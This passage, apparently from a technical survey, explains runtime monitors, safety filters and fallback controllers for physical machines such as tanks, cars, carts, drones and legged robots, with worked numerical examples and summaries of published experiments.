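As long as the measurements satisfy these conditions, the tank is behaving like the model, so the safety proof applies to it. In practice, the last condition needs some tolerance. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that a Simplex monitor checks only whether the controls are safe, whereas these monitors also check whether the system complies with the whole model. In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues extended the chain of proofs to the executable code and ran the resulting controllers and monitors on ordinary robot hardware.

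ModelPlex produces three monitors. The controller monitor checks each command before it takes effect and replaces any that fail. The model monitor checks the measured result afterwards. The prediction monitor checks whether a command would still be safe if the physics deviated from the model by up to a stated amount.

The tank example shows why the prediction monitor is necessary. Suppose the tank has a capacity of 10 litres and holds 9.4, and the controller runs once a second. The controller monitor permits an inflow of 0.6 litres per second. If a faulty valve lets in another 0.2 litres per second, the total reaches 10.2 litres after a second, and the tank is already overflowing when the model monitor raises its alarm. A prediction monitor that allows for a deviation of 0.2 litres per second would have permitted an inflow of only 0.4, and the tank would have been exactly full.

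Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that a fallback can fully recover from a wrong command, because the computer can discard the command before it reaches the actuators. Their corresponding theorem for wrong physics requires the fallback to act from the start of the deviation, before any measurement could have revealed it. Until a measurement can reveal the deviation, protection has to come from a bound on it, as in the worst-case designs.

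### Several candidate models

An alarm that the model is wrong is easier to act on if another verified model is ready. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, give a learning agent a set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof and ModelPlex monitors. The agent may take only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate. After each step, the computer removes the candidates that the measurements contradict, which can allow the agent more actions.

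For the braking car, the candidates might be maximum decelerations of 8, 6.5 and 5 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, these give stopping distances of 25, 31 and 40 metres, so the car must at first allow 40 metres to stop. If it then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the measurements rule out the weakest candidate, and 31 metres is enough.

Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent never becomes unsafe if one of its candidate models is accurate. In a cruise-control simulation, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and stayed constant within each episode. Their method had no safety violations in 1,000 training episodes, while their earlier method, which used a single model, had 204 more crashes. The candidate models included one with the right factor, so the simulation supports the theorem but does not test its main assumption, that one candidate is accurate.

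That assumption can fail in two ways. The true value may never have been in the set. If the car's real limit is 5.8 and it tries to brake at 7, the measurements rule out all three candidates. Or the true value may change to one the computer has already removed. If the road turns wet when only the 8 is left, the next hard stop rules that out too. Unlike the model bank of AL-Sunni and colleagues, the basic algorithm never readmits a candidate.

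Fulton and Platzer do not treat the case in which the evidence has ruled out every candidate model. Their published algorithm allows an action if every remaining model permits it, so when no models remain, it allows every action. An engineer who uses the algorithm has to add a rule that triggers the fallback in this case. Even then, none of the candidate models' proofs covers what the fallback does next.

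### Testing a learned certificate

A certificate may be wrong from the start if a neural network learned its barrier function from data. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests such a certificate without a model of the machine. Its barrier function B is high where h would be low. B is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state. If the expected value of B never rises from one step to the next, a machine that starts where B equals B₀ stays safe with probability at least 1 − B₀.

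The monitor tests whether B really does not rise on average. As in the e-value method for choosing margins, it keeps a number that starts at 1, but here a large number is evidence against the certificate. Each step multiplies it by

1 + bet × (change in B),

and the alarm sounds at 20 if the permitted probability of a false alarm is 5 per cent per episode. The bet must be small enough to keep every factor from becoming negative.

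A small bet can delay the alarm too long. Suppose B can change by at most 0.1 in a step, so the largest permissible bet is 10, and B is rising by 0.02 at every step. With a bet of 10, each factor is 1.2 and the alarm comes after 17 steps, during which B rises by 0.34. With a bet of 2, the alarm takes 77 steps, in which B would rise by 1.54, so the machine could be in an unsafe state long before the alarm. A large fixed bet can also delay the alarm if B falls before it rises. If B first falls by 0.01 a step for 50 steps, a bet of 10 shrinks the evidence to about 0.005, and it then takes far longer to reach 20. Cao and colleagues therefore adjust the bet to the recent changes in B.

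In one evaluation, a neural network controlled a robot from camera images and written instructions. Connecting the monitor to a predefined intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs. The barrier evaluation and monitoring took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step. The theorem limits false alarms but not missed or late ones. Cao and colleagues stress that an alarm means the certificate has lost statistical support, not that the machine is about to become unsafe.

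Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, present a monitor that uses noisy observations to estimate the probability of a violation within a set number of steps, for example while an aircraft approaches a runway with vehicles on it. Its model has a range for each transition probability, and the monitor reports the highest risk that these ranges allow. Given the same amount of data, it was safer and more accurate than monitors learned without a model. But it is conservative only if the real probabilities lie within the ranges, which the team learned from simulation runs. A change that takes the system outside these ranges can therefore make the certificate and its monitor wrong at the same time.

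### False alarms and missed changes

A broken assumption should not always lower confidence in a safety proof. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues plan a separate monitor for each assumption behind the safety proof of an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines. One assumption is that the sonar system misses no obstacle, and another is that the error in the measured distance to an obstacle stays within a limit. The controller does not use that distance while the system reports no obstacle, so an error in it should not lower confidence in the proof during that time.

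The probabilities that the monitored assumptions hold cannot simply be multiplied, because murky water can break several assumptions at once. If three relevant assumptions each hold with a probability of 95 per cent, all three hold with a probability of at least 85 per cent, however they depend on each other. The probability that the vehicle stays safe is at least as high, and may be higher because the vehicle may survive a broken assumption. The proposal is a position paper without test results.

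Even a monitor that checks only one assumption has to tell a real change from noise. Suppose it compares predicted and measured acceleration ten times a second, and the noise is normally distributed and independent from one reading to the next. If it raises an alarm whenever a reading is more than three standard deviations from the prediction, it will give about 97 false alarms an hour. Increasing the threshold to five standard deviations reduces this to one every two days, but a change that shifts the readings by three standard deviations then takes 4.4 seconds to detect on average, instead of 0.2 seconds.

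Averaging helps. If the monitor uses the mean of the last ten readings and a threshold of five times the standard deviation of that mean, false alarms remain as rare, and the monitor detects the same change in about 0.6 seconds. Smaller changes take longer to detect or go unnoticed.

Operators tired of false alarms may want to raise the threshold, but *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that doing so merely to reduce interventions can conceal declining safety. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also recommends watching for gradual signs, such as a safety filter intervening more often, because they can reveal shrinking margins before any single event counts as a failure.

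### How far the machine travels before the alarm

Suppose the monitor needs half a second to detect a change and the brakes need another 0.2 seconds to respond. A car at 20 metres per second travels 14 metres in that time. If its brakes can now slow it at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs another 40 metres to stop. The change must therefore become measurable while the car is at least 54 metres from the obstacle. The switching filter, which assumes a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, would not intervene until the car was 25 metres away. At 30 metres per second, the change must become measurable at least 111 metres away, and the filter would intervene at 56 metres.

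A late alarm still reduces the damage. If the change becomes measurable at 45 metres, the car starts to brake at 31 metres and hits the obstacle at 9.5 metres per second instead of the 12.2 it would reach without a monitor. But if the road turns wet when the car is 35 metres away, even instant detection cannot prevent a collision. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* asks designers to give every monitored condition a required response and a deadline for that response, because detecting an anomaly achieves nothing once a safe intervention is no longer possible.

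### Changes that stay hidden until the machine is pushed

These figures assume that the weaker brakes show up in the measurements. But on the wet road a monitor has the same difficulty as an adaptive filter, because prediction and measurement agree until something commands braking of more than 5 metres per second squared. With the switching filter, the first command above that level is the emergency stop.

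Gentle driving can raise confidence in the wrong model. Fisac and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the disturbance depends on the state but not on the command, so gentle braking at 20 metres per second counts as evidence about full braking at the same speed. With each gentle braking, the estimated disturbance stays near zero and its standard deviation shrinks, so λ stays high until the tyres slide.

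Mitsch and Platzer give wheel slip as an example of a difference between a command and its physical effect. A monitor that cannot measure such a difference directly has to infer it from how other variables change over time. This works once the wheels slip, but it cannot determine how much grip is left before they do.

The alternative is to test the limit on purpose. A car that briefly commands braking of 6 metres per second squared on an empty stretch of road would get only 5, and the monitor could measure the difference. A 0.3-second test would slow the car by 1.5 metres per second. One version of Fulton and Platzer's algorithm favours such experiments, choosing among actions that are safe under all remaining candidate models. They prove that it eventually rules out every wrong model, provided that in every state each wrong model has a safe action that would expose it. Only hard braking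 exposes a wrong model of tyre grip, and it may be dangerous in ways that the models omit, such as when another car is close behind. The test result also applies only to the stretch of road where the test took place.

### When the fallback uses the rejected model

The fallback that takes over after an alarm often relies on the same model that the alarm has called into question. Fisac and colleagues compute the safe policy with the disturbance bound that the monitor later flags as doubtful. ModelPlex likewise takes its fail-safe action from the verified model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, states more generally that a shared failure in sensing, model or timing can invalidate both the check on a command and the fallback.

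Such a fallback can still work if the model is wrong about the size of an effect but right about its direction. Climbing took the quadrotor away from the fan, although the model did not include fans. Braking in a straight line still slows a car on a wet road, though less than expected. Swerving round the obstacle is riskier, because the car may slide off the road if its tyres cannot supply the planned sideways force.

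A designer who wants a guarantee after the alarm can prove the fallback safe under a wider bound than the main certificate uses. For the car, the proof could assume a deceleration of 5, while the filter normally assumes 8. That proof holds only if the car is at least 40 metres from the obstacle when the fallback starts to brake, and the filter normally lets it come as close as 25. If the road can turn wet at any moment, the car would always have to stay more than 40 metres away, plus the distance it travels before the alarm takes effect, so assuming 8 would have no benefit. Between 25 and 40 metres, the car's safety depends on the change giving some warning beforehand, as the fan did.

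## What the filter does when no certified action remains

An alarm helps only if some available command can still keep the machine safe. The cart's filter has no such command when its allowance D for the push is too large for the motor's limit u_max:

D − αx > u_max.

A gust can leave no certified action by carrying the cart closer to the line, which lowers x. Weak motors have the same effect because they lower u_max. An engineer or an adaptive filter can also do this by raising D, even when the cart is in no danger.

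One of the filters Fikri simulated for comparison on his balancing robot allowed for any push of up to 12 newtons. It had no acceptable torque at the start, when the robot was upright and motionless. Guarding against a push from one side required at least 0.76 newton-metres in one direction, and guarding against a push from the other side required at least as much in the opposite direction, so a stronger motor would not have helped. Fikri's own filter, which estimates the push, did better. But when he reran the 16 earlier cases with nonlinear equations instead of linear ones, under the same tight torque limit, it ran out of acceptable torques in 8 of them, between 1.8 and 2.6 seconds into the run.

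The proofs usually do not cover the case where no certified action remains. The safety theorem of AL-Sunni and colleagues assumes that an acceptable command exists at every step, and Fikri's formula defines a command only while an acceptable one exists. The software still has to send the motors a command, so a programmer has to choose a rule that the proof does not cover.

### Six rules on the same cart

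Suppose α is 1 per second, the motor's limit is 1 metre per second, and the main controller always commands full speed towards the line. The cart is 30 centimetres from the line and approaching it at 0.3 metres per second when a push of 0.5 metres per second begins. The motor could resist this push, but an overcautious monitor raises D from 0 to 1.4. The filter now requires the cart to retreat at 1.1 metres per second, which exceeds the motor's limit.

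The table compares six rules, with two versions of the one that relaxes the constraint. That rule minimises the squared change to the main controller's command plus a penalty weight times the squared shortfall from the condition, and it applies throughout. The other rules apply until the motor can meet the condition again, 40 centimetres from the line. Positive commands move the cart away from the line, and negative positions are beyond it.

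| Rule | First command (m/s) | Position after 1 s (m) | Final position (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the main controller's command through | −1.0 | −1.20 | none: drifts out at 1.5 m/s |
| Repeat the last command | −0.3 | −0.50 | none: drifts out at 0.8 m/s |
| Stop the motor | 0.0 | −0.20 | none: drifts out at 0.5 m/s |
| Replay a stored plan: retreat at 0.3 m/s for 1 s, then stop | 0.3 | 0.10 | none: drifts out at 0.5 m/s |
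| Relax the constraint, penalty weight 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.60 |
| Relax the constraint, penalty weight 100 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Take the least unsafe command | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

Four of the rules let the cart drift away without limit, although the motor is twice as strong as the push. With a penalty weight of 1, the filter balances the safety condition against commands from the main controller that would move the cart over the line, and the cart settles 60 centimetres past it. A weight of 100 gives almost the same result as choosing the least unsafe command, which here is the one with the smallest shortfall.

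If the push were 1.2 metres per second, no rule could hold the cart. The least unsafe command would still delay the crossing to 1.5 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds under the main controller's command, and the gust might end before then. On machines with several safety conditions, the rule is harder to write, because the engineer has to decide which condition the machine should violate first.

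*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares four responses to a rejected command in experiments with a robot that takes apart used batteries: holding still, retreating, projecting the command onto the barrier condition, and searching a sample of commands for an acceptable one. Compared with retreating, projection raised the hazard rate by 9 to 14 percentage points and the sampled search raised it by 15 to 33, without a significant gain in task success. Holding still lowered task success by 28 to 30 points and had no measurable effect on hazards. The filter used these responses whenever it rejected a command, even if an acceptable one existed. Still, the results suggest that making the smallest change to a dangerous command is a poor choice when it leaves the robot close to the hazard.

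### The collisions in the drone simulation

AL-Sunni and colleagues' software used the first rule in the table. When the optimisation failed, it applied the main controller's command, which flew the drone straight towards its goal without regard to obstacles. Every failure they examined occurred because no available command met all the conditions. The three adaptive designs they compared with their model bank collided in 21 of 78 runs. Before every collision, the filter had run out of acceptable commands near an obstacle and the software had passed the unfiltered command through.

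The lower success rates of those designs therefore reflect both how well each design estimated the wind and payload and what the software did when the filter found no acceptable command. The estimates probably contributed, because the three designs left out the payload's effect on thrust. A filter with that error intervenes too late and can let the drone reach a state where no command is acceptable.

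The simulation does not show how many of the 21 collisions a better rule would have prevented. Some of the drones may already have been unable to avoid a collision, whatever the software did. Others may have hit an obstacle only because the software stopped acting to avoid it. An unwanted acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, applied for one 0.02-second step, moves a drone by 1 millimetre and changes its speed by 0.1 metres per second. A single unfiltered command would therefore rarely cause a collision unless the drone was already about to hit something, but a long run of them easily could.

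Rerunning all the designs with the least unsafe command as the rule would help to separate the two effects. If the adaptive designs then collided much less often, the original rule was largely the cause of their collisions. It would also help to know how often each filter ran out of commands without a collision, but the paper does not report this. The gap between 62 and 100 per cent therefore does not measure how much better the model bank estimates disturbances.

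### Returning to the safe set

A relaxed constraint can keep the software running without bringing the machine back to the safe set. Optimal-decay filters, for example, replace the barrier condition with dh/dt ≥ −ωαh and choose ω together with the command, with a penalty for moving ω away from its normal value. In the cart example, raising ω from 1 to 4/3 lowers the required speed from 1.1 to 1 metre per second, which the motor can supply. At the line, h is zero, so changing ω has no effect. Beyond the line, h is negative, so a lower ω makes the condition easier to meet. If nothing is pushing the cart, the filter can set ω to zero and leave the cart standing on the wrong side indefinitely.

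*Optimal Decay Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) prevents this with a lower limit on the decay rate. The limit forces the machine back towards the safe set, but only while some command satisfies the stricter constraints. The relaxation also adds no control authority. In Fikri's comparison, an optimal-decay filter completed none of the 16 runs under the tight torque limit.

Wabersich and Zeilinger build the return into the filter with predictive barrier functions. Their filter plans several steps ahead and allows each planned state to violate the constraints by some amount, called slack. It solves two problems in turn:

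1. It finds the plan with the least total slack.
2. Among the plans with no more slack than that, it chooses the one whose first command is closest to the main controller's.

The first problem always has a solution, so the filter always has a command to send. The least total slack is called the predictive barrier function. Unlike h, this function is zero where a plan without violations exists and positive elsewhere. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that if the machine behaves as the model predicts, it returns to the region where the function is zero.

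In a simplified version for the cart, which omits the tightening of the later constraints, the cart is 30 centimetres over the line and can retreat by 10 centimetres per step. The best plan has violations of 30, 20 and 10 centimetres, which total 60. The total falls to 30 after one step, then to 10, then to 0. An unmodelled push that halves the cart's speed doubles the return time to six steps, but the total still falls at every step. If the push is stronger than the motor, the total rises and the cart does not come back, even though the filter still has a command to send.

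*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) certifies only a recovery controller and leaves the main controller uncertified. It proves that the recovery controller makes the machine converge exponentially to a reference path from any state in a tube around that path. A monitor must switch to the recovery controller while the state is still inside the tube. The main controller can be aggressive or experimental and needs no model, but the recovery controller still needs an accurate one.

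### Stored plans

Another approach is to make sure in advance that a certified action is always available. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, keep a complete escape plan stored at every step. The main controller proposes a command, and a second controller extends it into a sequence that should bring the machine to safety. A decision module then checks, by simulation or by reachability analysis if there are disturbances, whether the machine would stay safe forever if it followed the sequence and then kept repeating the last command. If the sequence passes, it becomes the stored plan and the machine carries out its first command. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the machine continues with the previously stored plan.

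Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers output, so neither controller needs its own proof. The result requires that the system start with a safe plan and that the decision module accept only safe plans. If the module checks plans against a wrong model, it can accept an unsafe one. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an accurate model, but argue that this is no great burden because traditional offline proofs need one too. The comparison is fair, but a stored plan can be more sensitive to a wrong model than an ordinary fallback controller.

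In the car example, the plan at 20 metres per second might be to brake fully for 2.5 seconds and then keep acceleration at zero. With the assumed deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car stops after 25 metres. On the wet road, it has covered 34 metres after 2.5 seconds and is still moving at 7.5 metres per second. It then releases the brakes, as planned, and rolls on. A fallback that brakes until the measured speed is zero would have stopped the car after 40 metres.

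A new plan based on the latest measurements normally replaces the old one and corrects some of this error. The danger comes when no new plan arrives, for example because both controllers have crashed, which is the situation stored plans are meant for.

*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) handles disturbances by storing a sequence of feedback laws, which calculate each command from the current state, instead of a list of fixed commands. On the cart, the stored law could be to drive towards a point one metre from the line at 1 metre per second for each metre remaining. The cart would then return to 40 centimetres from the line in 0.7 seconds despite the push, and the filter could take over again. The feedback law still fails if the push is stronger than the motor.

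Designers can also store several fallback controllers. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) calculate in advance the region of states from which each controller provably recovers. During operation, the decision module can choose among the controllers whose regions cover the current state and conditions. This leaves fewer states without a certified response, although every region still depends on a model.

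### When to hand control back

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two designs. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the condition that triggered the fallback ends. A latched system waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular position or an operator's approval.

Returning to the safe set is a weak condition for releasing control. In a simulation from the 2026 paper *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters*, the state started outside the safe set, at h = −1.35. A controller without a margin brought the state back into the set after 0.71 seconds, but it left again, and h had fallen to −5.3 by the end of the five-second run. With an adaptive controller that had a margin, the state returned after 0.53 seconds and stayed inside. A system that released control at the first crossing would have treated both runs as successful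 recoveries. A better condition would require h to stay above some positive level for a set time while predictions match the measurements.

The filter in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) stops a tool at the boundary around a hazard but does not move it away. With the filter alone, the tool would stay there for as long as the remote operator kept pushing. If the operator does keep pushing, the control system returns the arm to its initial pose, discards the operator's last target, and then stays paused until the operator authorises it again. Without that step, the arm could head straight back to the boundary once control returned.

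Latching is a drawback if the main controller could have recovered by itself. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, reports that a latching "safe-hold" shield can suppress even a capable spacecraft controller. He proposes a recovery deadline that is based on conformal prediction and accounts for the controller's adaptation. The learned controller keeps control while it can still be expected to recover, and the shield engages if it has not recovered by the deadline. With this rule, the controller remained "94.5% autonomous", and the shield still caught failures to recover.

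Like a conformal margin, the deadline is only as reliable as the recorded runs used to set it. A damaged thruster could make recovery slower than in any of those runs, so the shield would interrupt more recoveries that would have succeeded. The fallback also isn't guaranteed to be able to save the spacecraft when the deadline expires.

*Filtering for Liveness* (2026) sets a timer that allows for the fallback's return time. If the machine must be back in a certain region within 10 seconds of leaving it, and the fallback can always return it within 4, the main controller gets 6 seconds. During those 6 seconds, a filter keeps the machine where a 4-second return remains possible. The guarantee fails if a headwind missing from the designer's model makes the return take 5 seconds.

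### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping the motor was one of the rules that let the cart cross the line, because an unpowered cart rolls on a slope. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore treats a safe stop as a goal the controller has to reach, which takes more than suppressing the current command. It asks designers to report the states in which the machine can stop safely, along with the available control authority, the longest delay and the sensors the stop depends on.

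Some machines cannot stop where they are. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing site, and that fast fixed-wing aircraft could fly in circles that do not intersect until a person intervenes. A car can pull over, but not if it is on a railway line, and pulling over can itself injure someone. These plans need fuel, space and working sensors for longer than an immediate stop does.

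*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) lists four responses for when a robot has no acceptable action left, starting with stopping. If the stop fails, the robot reverses to the last state in which it had an acceptable action, then searches for a new plan, and finally calls a human operator. The design assumes that offline checks have shown braking to be acceptable in every state where the robot may operate. A wet floor can make that assumption false for the whole area at once. Reversing may also fail, because a person may have stepped behind the robot.

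*RISK* (2026), a method for auditing industrial control systems, simulates what happens after an alarm and sorts the failures into two kinds. In the first, the recovery procedure cannot prevent the violation in time. For instance, an alarm in a water treatment plant may come so late that reducing the inflow and opening the drain cannot stop a tank from exceeding its limit. In the second, the recovery procedure itself violates a different constraint, as an emergency drain might if it overfilled the next tank.

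*Physical AI* points out that a robot handing control to a person needs a safe way to wait if the handover takes longer than the remaining safety margin allows. Under a push of 1.2 metres per second, the cart crosses the line after 1.5 seconds even at full retreat, so an operator who needs five seconds to respond would be too late.

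## Learned fallbacks tested beyond their design range on legged robots

A walking robot may topple if it freezes in mid-stride, so its fallback must first bring it to a stable stance. The usual way to certify such a fallback is to compute every state from which the robot can reach a stable stance without falling, but this calculation is far too large for a four-legged robot.

### Why training replaces calculation

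*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) used robots with 36 state variables: six for the position and orientation of the torso, twelve for the joint angles, and 18 for the corresponding speeds. A grid with only ten values for each variable would have 10³⁶ points. A computer that handled a trillion points a second would need about 30 million billion years to go through them once. Exact methods can handle only five or six variables. Earlier filters for legged robots therefore relied on simplified models, which hold only near a particular kind of motion, such as a steady walk, and become ineffective when a shove disrupts that motion.

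*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) keeps the game that reachability analysis sets up between controller and disturbance, but trains neural networks to play it in simulation. One network is the fallback, and another, the adversary, is trained to cause a failure using disturbances within the stated bound. A third, the critic, estimates how close to failure the machine will come from each state. Training updates the adversary more often than the fallback, so the adversary can adjust to the fallback's current weaknesses. The fallback also trains against earlier adversaries, which discourages it from learning to beat only the latest one.

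Hsu and colleagues added a check on the trained fallback that runs during operation. Their filter computes a region containing every state the machine could reach under the fallback and any disturbance within the bound. It allows the main controller's action only if that region contains no failure. A poorly trained fallback fails the check more often, but the guarantee still holds. They tested the method on a simulated racing car with five state variables, few enough to compute the worst disturbance numerically. Under that disturbance, the filter had no safety violations, while the learned networks had some when used without the check.

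### One simulated game instead of every disturbance

Checking all disturbances makes a filter more cautious, and Nguyen and colleagues replaced this check with a single simulated game. Their gameplay filter runs a three-second simulation in which the robot takes the main controller's proposed action and then follows the fallback, while the learned adversary pulls on its torso. If the robot reaches a stable stance in that time without falling, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

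The score of a game is

max over τ of min{ℓ(x_τ), min over s ≤ τ of g(x_s)}.

The function g becomes negative when the software detects a fall, meaning that a corner of the torso has dropped below 10 centimetres or a knee below 5. The function ℓ is zero or positive only when the robot is in the target stance, with its torso lowered, all four feet near the ground and almost no movement. A score of zero or more therefore means that the robot reached the stance at some step τ without falling first.

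Running out of time counts as a loss. In simulation, the filter stayed safe even with the game shortened to a tenth of a second, although it intervened more often. A version that required only that the robot not fall during the game did worse than the unfiltered main controller when games were short, because it approved actions that led to a fall just after the game ended.

With a learned adversary, the fallback is no longer guaranteed to withstand every disturbance within the bound. Beating the worst possible adversary would give that guarantee, but the learned one may be weaker. If it never learned to pull sideways just as a hind leg leaves the ground, for example, the robot could win every simulated game and still fall when someone pulls it that way. A simulated fall is stronger evidence than a simulated win, which proves only that the robot survived one particular sequence of pulls. If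 the simulator is accurate, a fall proves that some permitted disturbance would topple the robot under this fallback. Nguyen and colleagues accept this limitation and write that the method should not "be placed in sole charge of a truly safety-critical system".

### Pulling robots with a rope

Training took place on flat ground, with forces of up to 50 newtons applied anywhere on the torso. For the physical tests, the team pulled two robots, a Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 and a Unitree Go2, by hand with a rope attached to a force meter. An external computer ran the filter and returned a decision about 3.5 times a second.

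The comparison on the S40 included a critic filter, which switches to the fallback when the critic's estimate falls below a threshold. The comparison on the Go2 included the manufacturer's walking controller.

| Robot and controller | Runs without a fall | Highest peak force in a successful run (N) | Lowest peak force in a failed run (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S40, gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 70.5 | 52.7 |
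| S40, critic filter | 4 of 10 | 80.9 | 40.0 |
| S40, no filter | 0 of 10 | – | 41.4 |
| Go2, gameplay filter | 8 of 10 | 215 | 104.4 |
| Go2, manufacturer's controller | 7 of 10 | 134.7 | 94.3 |
| Go2, no filter | 0 of 10 | – | 15.3 |

Both filters clearly helped a walking controller that fell in every run without them. The difference between the filters is less certain. If they were equally reliable, a gap at least as wide as seven against four would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The results for single pulls favour the gameplay filter more strongly. Of the pulls up to about 55 newtons, the S40 withstood 33 of 35 with the gameplay filter and 10 of 15 with the critic filter. Nguyen and colleagues offer the physical comparisons only as rough ones, because nobody can repeat a hand-applied pull exactly.

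With the filter, the Go2 did not fall in any of the five runs that stayed within the 50-newton training limit. It also stayed up in a run that included a 215-newton pull, more than four times that limit, though the average peak in the successful runs was only 42.4 newtons. The manufacturer's controller also survived all five of its runs within 50 newtons and did almost as well overall, so the filter can bring a fragile walking controller up to roughly the standard of a good commercial one.

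To test a disturbance entirely absent from training, the team built a 2 by 4 metre course with a 15-degree slope along one edge and two memory-foam mounds, 5 and 15 centimetres high. The S40 had no camera input, so it could not detect these features in advance. It completed all ten runs with the gameplay filter, five of ten with the critic filter and five of ten with no filter. If the gameplay filter made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. The improvement is probably real, but ten successes in ten runs are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 69 per cent.

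### How much of the strength comes from training?

Another test measured the strongest pull that each S40 controller could withstand from four ranges of direction. The fallback trained against an adversary withstood 100 to 150 newtons, depending on the direction, while a fallback trained against random disturbances withstood only 43 to 72 newtons. Each disturbance consists of six numbers, three for the force and three for the point where it acts, and random sampling rarely produces the most damaging combination.

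The controller that only holds the target stance did at least as well as the learned fallback in every direction, withstanding pulls of 140 to 174 newtons. A low stance with four feet on the ground evidently resists strong pulls without adversarial training. The learned fallback has the harder task of reaching that stance from mid-stride, and the strongest pull a robot survives measures that skill poorly. Fallbacks trained only to avoid falling, with no target stance, overreacted and flipped the robot over before anyone pulled the rope.

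### A simulated adversary trained to break the filter

Nguyen and colleagues searched for weaknesses more systematically than people pulling a rope do, by training a new adversary in simulation against each finished controller. They then played 1,000 games for each pairing, using the same 1,000 starting states every time. The gameplay filter kept the robot from falling in 84 per cent of games under random disturbances, but in only 3 per cent against the adversary trained to beat it.

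Some of those starting states may have been impossible to survive against the strongest permitted pulls, and no one can compute how many. But the fallback acting alone survived the same adversary in 17 per cent of games, so the filter failed in at least 140 games that the fallback alone survived. The filter had let the main controller act first, which allowed the robot to reach states from which the fallback could no longer save it.

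This result matters more for the certificate than the 215-newton pull does, because the simulated robot almost always fell even though the adversary had the same 50-newton limit as in training. The physical robot survived that pull, which was far outside the training range. Both results are possible because the size of a force matters less than its direction, its timing and the position of the legs.

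### MAGICS and the problem of unstable training

Adversarial training can also cycle without converging, as each network adapts to the other's latest behaviour. To prevent this, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICS*, made the adversary learn faster than the fallback and made the critic's updates account for how both will respond to them. They prove that training converges to a local equilibrium if it starts close enough to it. There, no small change to the adversary makes it more dangerous, and no small change to the fallback helps once the adversary has responded. A very different adversary could still be much more dangerous, so the proof does not restore the guarantee for every disturbance.

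The physical test again used a Go2 and a training limit of 50 newtons. A person pulled the MAGICS robot from several angles for 25 seconds, with a peak force above 120 newtons, and it stayed up throughout. A robot trained with ISAACS fell under pulls that peaked below 120 newtons. The paper shows how the forces varied over time but doesn't report the number of trials, so the test shows that the MAGICS robot can withstand such pulls but gives no failure rate. The person also applied different forces to the two robots.

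The simulations provide more evidence that the new training helps. In one version of a pendulum task, each controller played 500 games against each of three adversaries. The MAGICS controller won 67 to 79 per cent of them, and a controller with ordinary adversarial training won 53 to 60 per cent. However, these figures compare training methods on a machine much simpler than a legged robot, and the MAGICS controller still lost at least a fifth of its games.

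### Estimating the disturbance bound while walking

A fallback trained for one fixed disturbance bound can't adjust when the floor turns out to be slippery. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) therefore estimates the bound during operation. Its filter is designed to prevent collisions rather than falls, so it can use a much simpler model. In this model, a separate walking controller carries out commands for forward speed and turning rate. The model treats everything else, including foot slip and errors in following those commands, as a disturbance to the robot's position and heading.

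A neural network trained before deployment predicts the reachability value V for many obstacle arrangements and disturbance bounds. On the robot, the network receives a LiDAR scan and a disturbance bound estimated from recent movements and commands. If the robot starts to drift from its commanded path, the bound grows and the filter intervenes farther from obstacles. When the predicted V falls to zero, the filter picks from the commands that keep V from decreasing even under the worst disturbance within the estimated bound, choosing the one closest to the main controller's command.

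Lin and colleagues demonstrated the filter on a Unitree Go1 in narrow corridors, on rough ground and near moving obstacles, including with a person deliberately steering the robot towards collisions. The same filter worked with several planners and walking controllers without retraining, so it is more general than a fallback trained for one robot and one range of forces. However, it depends on the walking controller to keep the robot upright. A wider bound on the robot's position allows for a sliding foot but doesn't stop the robot from toppling. The theorem also requires the exact value function and a correct bound, while the robot uses a neural network's approximation of the value function and an estimate of the bound.

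### A human opponent in September 2026

A person trying to win a game disturbs a robot less predictably than a rope does. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a Go2 play against a human. The attacker had to reach a line before time ran out, and the defender had to prevent this. The robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Wu and colleagues used MAGICS to train a safety filter against a simulated worst-case opponent, then trained the main controller with the filter in place. Among the actions its critic rates as safe, the filter searches for the one closest to the main controller's action. If it finds none, it uses the learned fallback.

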